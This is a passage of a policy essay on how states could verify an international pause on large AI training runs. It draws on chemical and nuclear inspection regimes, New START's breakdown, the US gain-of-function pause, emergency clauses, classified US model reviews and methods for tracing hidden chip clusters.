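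Inspections help only if both sides want the agreement. Daley assumes that both governments value warning of each other's progress, and that neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that expected its lead to bring a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join.

His imagined agreement is also milder than a pause, because it permits large runs as long as the other side can watch, whereas a pause forbids them. Inspectors have a simpler task under a pause, since they need to know only whether a run exceeded the limit, not what a permitted run was for. But cheating on a pause is more rewarding, because the rival has stopped its own large runs.

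### Managed access, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a detailed procedure for admitting foreign inspectors to a site that the host wants to protect. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, so the procedure has no track record.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask for an inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether or not the host has declared it. It must name the site and explain its concern. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or beyond the convention's scope. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. In the MIRI draft, by contrast, the treaty's own Council must order a challenge inspection, and either the United States or China can veto it.

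The requesting state draws a perimeter around the site. The host has 24 hours from the team's arrival to propose a different one, which must enclose all of the original. If there is no agreement after another 72 hours at the site, the host's version stands. Meanwhile, the host must record every vehicle that leaves. Inspectors can watch the exits and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

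The host must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides then negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. The inspectors may spend up to 84 hours on the site, or longer if the host agrees.

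Under managed access, a host that keeps an area or object closed to inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has closed off is not being used for a banned purpose. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Much of this would work at a data centre. Inspectors could count covered racks, and a host could let them choose racks at random. Logging off the computers would be a bigger problem than at a chemical plant, because the computation is what the inspectors have come to check. The information on a chemical plant's screens usually has nothing to do with nerve agents.

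The timetable is also too slow. Twelve hours' notice and 108 hours of waiting add up to five days, in which about 5,800 H100s could start and finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, or about 2,300 on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Chemical work often leaves residues that a test can find days later, but chips leave no equally reliable evidence unless a device records their work at the time. A pause would therefore need continuous records, and managed access would mostly mean access to those records.

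### The American right to say no

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host country limit what inspectors see, but gives it no right to refuse a challenge inspection altogether. But under section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the American President may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". This exception is self-judging, because nobody else has to agree with the President, and a possible threat is enough. If a President used it against a valid request, other members could accuse the United States of breaking the convention.

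The United States negotiated an exclusion for national security activities into its nuclear inspection agreement with the IAEA. An Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and wider access to help it look for undeclared nuclear work. Article 1(b) of the US protocol, in force since 2009, excludes cases where the IAEA would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to associated locations and information. Article 1(c) also gives the United States the right to use managed access for the same activities. Article 1 gives the IAEA no way to contest an exclusion.

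The NPT recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, and it did not have to accept a protocol, so the IAEA lost less from the exclusion in the US protocol than it would have elsewhere. The model protocol for states without nuclear weapons allows managed access but contains no such exclusion. Those states can restrict what inspectors see, but the IAEA must still be able to obtain credible assurance that the location being inspected contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

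Of these two American powers, the right to refuse access would do less harm in a pause. A government can refuse only after somebody has asked, so the other parties know which site it closed and when, and they can respond. An exclusion lets a government leave a site out of its declarations without the other parties knowing. An agreement could also penalise refusal automatically by counting every chip at the closed site as unmonitored. If the invented country refused access to a site with 200,000 of its monitored chips, its estimated coverage would fall from 85% to 75% the same day.

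### Instruments that reveal only a verdict

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons without revealing the weapon's design. Under this project, called the Trilateral Initiative, an instrument would measure the plutonium behind an "information barrier" and show inspectors only whether it passed each test, such as whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. The three parties never put the system into use. The host needs to trust that such an instrument won't store or transmit secrets, and the inspector needs to trust that the host hasn't rigged it.

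Harack and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They would install verification hardware in data centres, with each device doing only one job. Such a device is simple enough for experts from both countries to examine thoroughly, which is hardly possible with a modern AI chip. They would also create a mutually verified data centre, which would use machines both sides had checked to analyse data without exposing it.

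To combine the two parts, a device on the cables between chips could compute a digital fingerprint of the data passing through. This short number would not reveal the data, but altered data would produce a different one. The host would keep the data and give the inspectors only the fingerprints. The inspectors would later choose some fingerprints at random, and the host would send the matching work to the mutually verified centre. The centre would check that the work matches its fingerprint, rerun it, and report whether it was what the host had claimed, without the inspectors ever seeing the military's data or model.

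The number of pieces to rerun depends on how much of the work is forbidden. If a fraction *f* of the recorded work belongs to a forbidden run and inspectors choose *n* pieces at random, the chance that they pick at least one piece of that run is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

A forbidden run that used all 200,000 of the invented country's exempt chips for three and a half hours would be about 0.04% of their work for the year. About 7,500 samples would give a 95% chance of including part of that run. If each sample were one chip's work for one hour, the centre would rerun 7,500 chip-hours out of roughly 1.75 billion. Sampling could therefore find, with little computation, a run too short for an electricity meter to detect.

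The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a piece of a forbidden run when they pick it. An hour of one chip's work on a forbidden run may look the same as an hour on a lawful run a thousand times smaller, so the records also have to show how the pieces fit together. The calculation also assumes that the devices recorded everything, because work on an unmonitored chip cannot turn up in a sample, however many samples the inspectors take.

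Some evidence suggests that checks can give inspectors a verdict and little else. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, though he says this does not show that a whole verification regime could withstand a hostile state. He also warns that individually harmless answers can reveal secrets when taken together. A year of routine reports could show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records.

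### Auditors inside the building

Human inspectors can notice things that nobody thought to build an instrument to detect, and AI companies have begun to let a few outsiders in. METR, the evaluation group that reviewed OpenAI's systems, has tried placing a tester inside a developer. According to a METR staff member who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the first such exercise involved one METR employee, who attended meetings with his own manager for three weeks without revealing how it was going.

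One auditor checking one company can keep its secrets strictly. An auditor from the rival country would find this harder at a classified site, because her government would want to know everything she saw. The agreement would have to specify what she may report. An auditor from the host country could get a clearance more easily, but the rival would have less reason to believe her.

Two recent proposals for outside auditing of American companies would not give inspectors access to classified programmes. On December 3, 2026, six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The next day Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers'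 internal systems, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports.

| Tool | What a verifier could learn | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and electricity meters | How large and how busy a site is | The technology exists, but no international AI agreement uses it |
| Rerunning sampled work | Whether the work matches the host's description | Amodo has a trial system for one rack |
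| Narrow-purpose recording devices | Whether the host has altered its records | Need development and testing by both sides |
| Mutually verified data centre | A verdict on secret work | Proposed |
| Embedded auditors | Whatever the host lets them see and report | Early exercises at AI companies |

The verification technology that a classified site would need most has not been developed yet. Rivals would have to develop much of it together, since neither would trust a machine that the other designed alone.

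### Should outsiders see all AI research?

A more radical proposal would replace the narrow verdict with nearly complete openness. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI. The plan centres on "total research transparency". As Planned Obsolescence describes it, anyone could see roughly anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The trained models would remain locked away, even from researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

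The METR staff member supports the idea because of METR's experience preparing its Frontier Risk Report on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show that every question was obviously connected to the danger that a model might act against its developers' wishes, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the material, and when outsiders joined the discussion, they raised considerations the group had missed. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of asking for the blueprints.

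With full transparency, outsiders would not need to know in advance what to ask. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a strong motive to catch a competitor, could read the code and object. Rules could also be looser, because many informed people would notice violations of their spirit.

The plan would destroy most of the value of the companies' intellectual property and give up much of the United States' lead over China, losses that Planned Obsolescence admits are very large. Some of the companies' secrets may already be exposed to state-backed hackers. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Daily Sabah, leading American laboratories rank at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale, though Reuters could not verify the report. Even if the report is correct, secrets that a skilled spy might steal are still worth more than public ones.

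A pause's limit on FLOP protects less as training becomes more efficient, so the MIRI draft restricts research on efficient methods. Open research would make violations at large laboratories easier to notice, but it would also make violations with small clusters easier, because even the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could read the best training code.

Total transparency, taken literally, rules out classified AI research programmes, so it also offers no way to inspect one. That might be the right rule for research on the most dangerous systems, but the armies and intelligence agencies that objected to inspection would object even more to publishing their research.

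The choice between full and filtered transparency should depend on the rule being checked. A machine that answers only yes or no could in principle settle a narrow question such as "Did any run here exceed 10^24 FLOP?" But "Is anyone here researching a forbidden training method?" is much more open-ended. Inspectors cannot list every suspicious experiment in advance, so a filter that passes only the answers they expected to need will hide anything they did not anticipate. Planned Obsolescence expects that a more limited system based on outside auditors is the realistic outcome, and favours placing more of them inside companies. This may be enough for a pause on large runs, but the pause's research ban would still be hard to check.

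### The secret American framework for reviewing AI models

Inspectors and regulators can have secrets too. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to give the US government up to 30 days' access to powerful new models before release. Federal agencies were to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The order does not pause AI development, but it shows how little outsiders can learn about a government that checks AI against a secret standard.

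*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) gives a sensible reason to classify the tests: an adversary who had them could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But Hickok objects that the secrecy extends much further than this. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Even a model's developers may not learn how it scored if they lack clearance. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) adds that the NSA's Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

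The administration finished the framework for these reviews by August 1 but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four government offices on September 1 to obtain the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The lawsuit first produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

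On October 30 the government withheld everything else it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them. The framework is seven pages long. Most of the other records identify for AI laboratories the "trusted partners" that may use a covered model before its release. The government also withheld the document it cited for the framework's legal authority. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it did so despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy.

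The government withheld the seven-page text partly under the legal exemption for classified national security information. It was still secret in early November, and no report of its publication had appeared by early December.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers have read the secret review rules, while developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A small company that hasn't seen the rules cannot prepare for the review, and nobody outside can check whether the NSA treats favoured and unpopular companies alike.

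Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, it could block the access that foreign inspectors would need. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had passed a US review, Beijing would have no way to judge what passing meant.

A government could publish the rules while keeping the tests secret. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification. The Federation of American Scientists similarly suggests that cleared staff at federally funded research centres check the classified tests, while the standards institute NIST publishes the criteria for trusted partners. But the US government has become less open. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the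 small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research, and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

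## What happens to verification in an emergency?

Negotiators can settle exemptions and inspection rules years in advance, but in a war, a pandemic or a large cyberattack, a government may want to set some of those rules aside within hours. It could do this in four ways, some of which would weaken verification much more than others.

In an emergency, a government could use a waiver to let one project exceed the pause's limit. For example, a government under cyberattack might use one to train a defensive model. It could also suspend inspections, which leaves the limit in force but stops outsiders from checking compliance. It could requisition chips, taking control of hardware that belongs to someone else, usually a company. Finally, it could withdraw from the agreement, which ends its obligations altogether, normally after a notice period.

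| Act | Who would decide | Notice to other parties | What a verifier could still observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waive the limit for one project | An agreed body, or the government alone if the clause is self-judging | Could come before the run starts | As much as before, if inspections continue |
| Suspend inspections | Both sides together, or the host alone | Depends on the agreement | Satellite images, and any data the host still sends |
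| Requisition chips | The national government, under its own emergency laws | Usually none under those laws | Where the chips are, but not what they compute if the new operator keeps inspectors out |
| Withdraw | The departing government | Three months under the NPT, 12 months under the MIRI draft | In principle as much as before until the notice runs out, then only what intelligence agencies can collect |

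Governments already have requisition powers. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies prioritise defence orders, which could force a cloud company to provide computing time. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers requisition property through emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days, or within seven if Parliament does not approve them. Neither law requires anyone to tell a foreign inspector when these powers are used. The MIRI draft requires a government to report emergency transfers of chips, but a government can requisition a data centre without moving the chips.

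Monitoring can continue after a government requisitions a facility or grants a waiver. The new operator of a requisitioned facility, for example, could let the inspectors stay. The verifier loses its view of the work only if the government also stops the monitoring, and an agreement could treat that as a separate decision that needs its own justification.

### Who decides that there is an emergency?

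Existing treaties handle emergencies in three different ways. Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice (not six, as Finke states) and describe the events. Nobody has to approve the reasons, so the decision is self-judging.

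Only North Korea has used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. It had expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December, so they could no longer monitor its nuclear sites by the time of the second announcement. Many parties to the treaty do not recognise the withdrawal.

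The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty, is stricter. Article 4 lets a state derogate from, or temporarily set aside, some obligations in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency and do no more than the situation strictly requires. It must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has set aside and why, and tell them again when the derogation ends. A state can never set aside certain rights, such as the right not to be tortured.

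The Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, reviews whether states have met the conditions of Article 4, although it cannot force them to comply. In April 2020 the Committee complained that several states had taken emergency measures against COVID-19 without giving the formal notice that Article 4 requires.

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Ukraine challenged Russia's use of this exception after Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods through its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, and that the World Trade Organization (WTO) could not review that decision.

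In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel disagreed, holding that whether an emergency exists is an objective question that a panel can answer. A government may decide what its essential security interests are and what protecting them requires, but it must act in good faith, and its measures must have a plausible connection to the emergency. The exception is therefore only partly self-judging. Russia still won, because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency. The ruling came more than three years after the restrictions began, and a pause could not wait that long for a judgment. Members also sometimes reject such rulings, as the United States did in 2022 when other panels found that the exception did not justify its steel and aluminium tariffs.

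Article 4 is the most useful model for a pause, particularly its list of obligations that still apply in any emergency. An AI agreement could let governments waive the training limit under strict conditions but never let them stop the monitoring.

Scher and colleagues model the MIRI draft's withdrawal clause on self-judging clauses, so a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, and during that year it must either place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find. Few governments would comply, because they would have to give up their AI hardware just after deciding that their supreme interests were in danger.

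Finke describes an unusual rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A party that is in an armed conflict when its 12-month notice of withdrawal ends remains bound until the conflict is over. No party has tested this rule, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. A similar rule in an AI pause agreement would keep governments bound during a war, when they would most want to leave.

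### The pause on risky virus research, 2014–2017

The United States has run a research pause with an emergency exception. In 2014, accidents at federal laboratories made officials reconsider the risks of gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new or stronger abilities. On October 17, the government stopped releasing new money for experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. MERS and SARS are coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory disease. The government required contractors to stop work, but asked researchers with existing grants and privately funded laboratories to stop voluntarily.

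*U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), a set of answers from the Department of Health and Human Services, explains how the exception worked. A researcher first contacted the official in charge of the grant or contract. Agency staff decided whether the pause covered the experiment and whether it might qualify for an exception. The head of the agency then had to determine in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", so the agency funding the research also judged whether it was urgent.

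Published counts of the affected projects differ because officials first had to work out which experiments the pause covered. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) reported that letters had gone to at least 14 institutions, and contrasted the 18 grants or contracts with the 1,008 grants that one NIH institute issued in fiscal year 2013. By mid-December, NIH had exempted five studies that used mice to study MERS and two studies on flu, according to KASU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014).

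When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said the government had paused 21 projects and later funded 10 of them (48%) through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The seven early exemptions are probably among the ten, in which case NIH granted most of the ten within about two months.

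NIH may have granted the MERS exemptions more because the rule was too broad than because the work was urgent. The researchers wanted mice that the virus could make ill, so they could test vaccines and drugs. At a public meeting, they argued that their changes to the virus would make MERS worse for mice but probably not for people. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the riskier flu experiments, found this convincing. The next day, NIH told the researchers they could resume.

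An AI pause with a low limit would probably face the same pressure. A company with a harmless medical model at 2 × 10^24 FLOP would look for any way to get permission, and an emergency waiver might be the quickest. Negotiators could provide a separate procedure for correcting the pause's scope, so that emergency waivers would be rarer and an unusual one would attract more attention.

The virus pause also lasted much longer than its designers intended. They planned a 12-month review, but the pause was to end only when the government adopted a new policy, which took 38 months. Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had helped start the controversy, doubted that any calculation of risks and benefits would settle the matter, telling NPR that "it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere".

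The government still knew which projects it was funding after it granted the waivers. It had less reason to know about privately funded projects, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that the moratorium should have covered them too. Shea also warned that the research might move to countries with fewer restrictions. The case gives a rough idea of how readily officials grant exceptions to their own rules, but not of how a rival government would react to those exceptions, since nobody abroad was relying on the pause.

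### How New START inspections stopped and never resumed

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It entered into force in 2011 and allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved. These methods supported one another, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. For example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites follow them.

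In March 2020 the two governments agreed to halt inspections because of COVID-19. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, the halt was supposed to last only until May 1. It continued, and each side carried out just two inspections that year. The governments began discussing a restart in 2021 but could not agree on terms.

By August 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine and Western countries had imposed sanctions. When the United States tried to resume inspections under New START, Russia refused and used a provision in the treaty's protocol to exempt all its sites. It complained that its inspectors and flight crews had trouble getting visas and other documents (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). The United States replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections, and later accused Russia of misusing the exemption (Arms Control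 Association, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*).

On February 28, 2023, Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the New START treaty, although it promised to respect the treaty's limits. It stopped sending the data and notifications that the treaty required. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but stopped sending its own data in March and its notifications in June. Inspections had been halted for what was planned to be about six weeks, but they still had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026, almost six years later.

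| Period | Inspections | Data and notifications | Satellites and other national technical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | No | Russia's stopped at once, America's by June 2023 | Yes |

The final breakdown had far more to do with the war than with the pandemic, but because of the pandemic, inspections had already stopped when relations collapsed. Russia could keep inspectors out by declining to restart inspections, which is easier than expelling them. Both sides had considered the halt a reasonable emergency measure in 2020, but by 2022 it had become a bargaining position.

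The loss of inspections mattered most for warheads. One missile can carry several under its nose cone, and satellite images cannot show how many. During an inspection, the host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year. The host did not know in advance which missile they would choose, so a false declaration risked discovery.

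In its last declaration, dated September 1, 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit (*United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*). American officials had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). They thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. With national technical means, the United States could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one.

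The same report calls this a serious compliance concern but does not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security interests. The United States could tolerate a long gap in inspections because it could have missed only a few extra warheads, which make little difference when each side has about 1,500.

### What 200,000 chips could do in 90 days

A similar gap would be much more dangerous in an AI pause. Suppose the invented country requisitions 200,000 of its monitored chips during a crisis and sends the inspectors home for 90 days. At the useful speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second for each chip, the total is

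200,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 600 times the limit in the MIRI draft. Under Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, the figure would be about 1.5 × 10^27. Both figures are maximums, reached only if the chips run continuously on a single forbidden project.

The gap in verification would be unsafe even in a genuine emergency. If 95% of the chips were doing emergency work, the other 10,000 could still perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP during the gap, which is 30 times the limit.

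Ninety days is an ordinary notice period in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and the NPT requires three months. Such periods suit weapons programmes that still need much more time than that after withdrawal. North Korea already had spent nuclear fuel containing plutonium when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, but it did not test a bomb until October 2006. Other governments had years to negotiate or apply pressure, although they failed to stop it.

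An AI developer that already has the chips can do the forbidden work within the notice period itself.

| Period | Example | What 200,000 chips could do |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Time to admit a challenge inspection under the MIRI draft | 7 times the limit |
| 5 days | Time to answer another party's concern under the MIRI draft | 35 times |
| 30 days | Life of British emergency regulations | 200 times |
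| 90 days | Notice of withdrawal from the Chemical Weapons Convention | 600 times |
| 4 months | Notice that Finke recommends | 800 times |
| 12 months | Notice of withdrawal under the MIRI draft | 2,500 times |

These figures apply only without monitoring. If inspectors remained on site, a year's notice would give other governments a year to respond. A long notice period is therefore very dangerous unless monitoring continues, in which case it is valuable.

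A long notice period can also encourage cheating. Finke sets the period at four months because a party that discovers a country outside the agreement is catching up might break the agreement if it had to wait a year to respond. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile in a set of 86 international agreements.

Negotiators should therefore choose the notice period and the longest permitted gap in monitoring separately. The FLOP rule determines the longest gap. If no gap may be long enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP, up to about 29,000 chips can go unmonitored for 24 hours, about 4,100 for a week, and only about 320 for 90 days (130 on the faster assumptions). The 200,000 chips in the example can go unmonitored for at most three and a half hours.

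### Would the proposed remedies work?

An automatic expiry date could not prevent a forbidden training run during an emergency, just as it could not under a standing exemption. It could keep an emergency measure from becoming permanent, but only if someone can enforce the expiry. The halt to New START inspections had an end date, and both governments let it pass. When the United States later wanted to resume inspections, it needed Russia to admit the inspectors.

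Engineers could in principle design chips to enforce an expiry date automatically. A chip might need a new digital permit every few days and stop working without one. Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let either government permanently shut off the other's monitored clusters. A rival could use such a switch as a weapon, so a government that feared war would be reluctant to accept it, particularly if its hospitals or armed forces depended on the same chips.

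Advance notice would be a much easier requirement to meet. Before waiving a limit or requisitioning a data centre, a government would tell the verifier which chips were involved, what it intended to do and when the measure would end. Even an hour's warning would let the verifier save its latest readings and watch the site more closely. A dishonest government could send the same notice, so the notice would prove little about what the chips were doing. A government under sudden attack might also not have time to give notice first. An agreement could then accept notice within a few hours, but some states' failure to report their COVID-19 measures suggests that some governments would send it late or not at all.

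Sealed logs would protect a government's secrets during a crisis and let inspectors examine the work afterwards. The recording devices that Harack and colleagues propose could store encrypted records inside the site and send out only their digital fingerprints each day.

Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of the logs to find a single forbidden run. A run of exactly 10^24 FLOP would use about 0.16% of what 200,000 chips could do in 90 days. By the same sampling formula as for classified sites, checking about 1,900 random chip-hours out of 432 million would give a 95% chance of including part of the run. The inspectors would still have to recognise it, and the devices would have to survive three months in a building that the host controls. An agreement could treat missing records like a refused inspection, even if the host blamed a power cut.

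A log's main weakness is that inspectors read it after the event, when the model may already exist. The threat of punishment on discovery might deter some governments, but it might not deter one that expects the model to give it a decisive advantage.

Continuing to monitor while the limit is waived avoids this delay. Suppose a government announces a run of 10^25 FLOP for cyber defence and keeps the inspectors at the site. The rival would know about the run and its rough size, and would not have to plan for the 6 × 10^26 FLOP that the chips could perform unobserved. It could object, prepare or ask for a similar waiver. Russia did roughly the reverse after February 2023, when it promised to keep to the limits but ended the monitoring.

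This would suit governments that mainly fear being overtaken, as would an exemption that still requires reporting. It would be less suitable for governments that fear nobody could control the resulting model, since even a well-monitored run could end in disaster. Those who share MIRI's view would want a second, higher limit that no waiver could lift.

Of these remedies, continued monitoring helps verification most and should be the default for every emergency measure. Where a government cannot accept people inside a site, sealed logs are the best substitute. In both cases, any gap should have an absolute time limit.

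### Would a government in real danger obey?

A government that believes its survival is at stake may ignore the treaty's verification rules. It could expel the inspectors and cut the cables to the recording devices, and explain later or not at all. North Korea and Russia both ended inspections when they chose to, and no treaty clause stopped them. Treaty wording cannot prevent this in the worst emergencies, because it cannot make a government value the treaty above its own survival.

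Most emergencies are less extreme. The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, but both wanted to keep the treaty, and in February 2021 they extended it for five years. If a rule had required some substitute for inspections during the pandemic, they might well have accepted it. Such rules are for governments that want to deal with a crisis and remain in the agreement.

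Clear rules also make violations easier to notice. If an agreement allowed vague emergency measures, a rival could not tell whether a data centre that stopped reporting was violating it. If the agreement required notice within hours and continuous recording, failing to provide either would be a breach, and other governments could react the same day. The MIRI draft's dispute procedure is slower, giving a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself.

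A fast reaction carries its own risk. The MIRI draft would let parties take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against a state when credible evidence shows that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. Sanctions and other peaceful measures normally come first, but not in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government that disconnected its monitors during a war might therefore give its rival a reason to attack, even if it was only protecting military secrets. This gives governments a strong incentive to keep monitoring running, but an earthquake or a failed power line could interrupt it and start a dangerous confrontation. Governments could reduce that risk by setting up spare power supplies, duplicate recording devices and a direct line to each other before any crisis began.

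## How would a secret project come to light?

Other governments can see when a government disconnects its monitors in a crisis, but a covert project on undeclared chips gives them no such warning, so somebody has to find it.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four jobs.

| Job | Example of a violation | What equipment could do |
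|---|---|---|
| Check that declared work is what the party says it is | A company reports a large training run as a small one | Rerun samples of the work, or read records signed by the chips |
| Check that declared work follows the rules | A company openly trains a model on forbidden data | Test the model and its data on trusted machines |
| Check that declared chips do no other work | Part of a declared cluster runs an unreported job | Compare network traffic or power use with the declared work |
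| Check that nobody has hidden chips | A government runs a cluster that it never declared | Trace chips from the factory, or build chips that refuse forbidden work |

The proposal has six layers of evidence. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle do all four jobs, so the regime would survive the failure of any one layer. The equipment needs much more research before rival states could trust it, but the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation.

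Equipment contributes least to the last job in the table, because the technical layers have to control chips before anyone can hide them. They therefore do little about chips that companies have already sold. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and site inspections as supplementary methods rather than layers. They list 15 such methods, which they consider too limited or too easy to defeat for a verifier to rely on.

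A government that wants to cheat will probably choose the violation that is least likely to be detected, so the whole regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations on declared chips but only 20% of hidden clusters, a careful cheat would build a hidden cluster and face a 20% chance of being caught.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret sites. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, so a verifier knows where to start. A search for data centres would also turn up many irrelevant buildings, since more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI when they wrote. Some of these buildings run classified government networks,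 and their owners would be the least willing to let inspectors in. They add that small sites are very hard to find.

Supply records show how many chips a factory shipped and who bought them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest comparing customs data with the needs of declared data centres, and having banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. A surge in imports would then stand out, but it could have an innocent explanation, such as a company stocking up before a price rise or a reseller passing the chips on to another country. Customs data also omit chips that a country makes and uses at home, and sales records don't show what a chip computes.

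According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the private research organisation Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that owned them, but identified the facilities that housed only 15% of them. Governments should do better, because Epoch AI concentrated on sites that public sources could confirm, but a chip's owner is evidently much easier to identify than its location.

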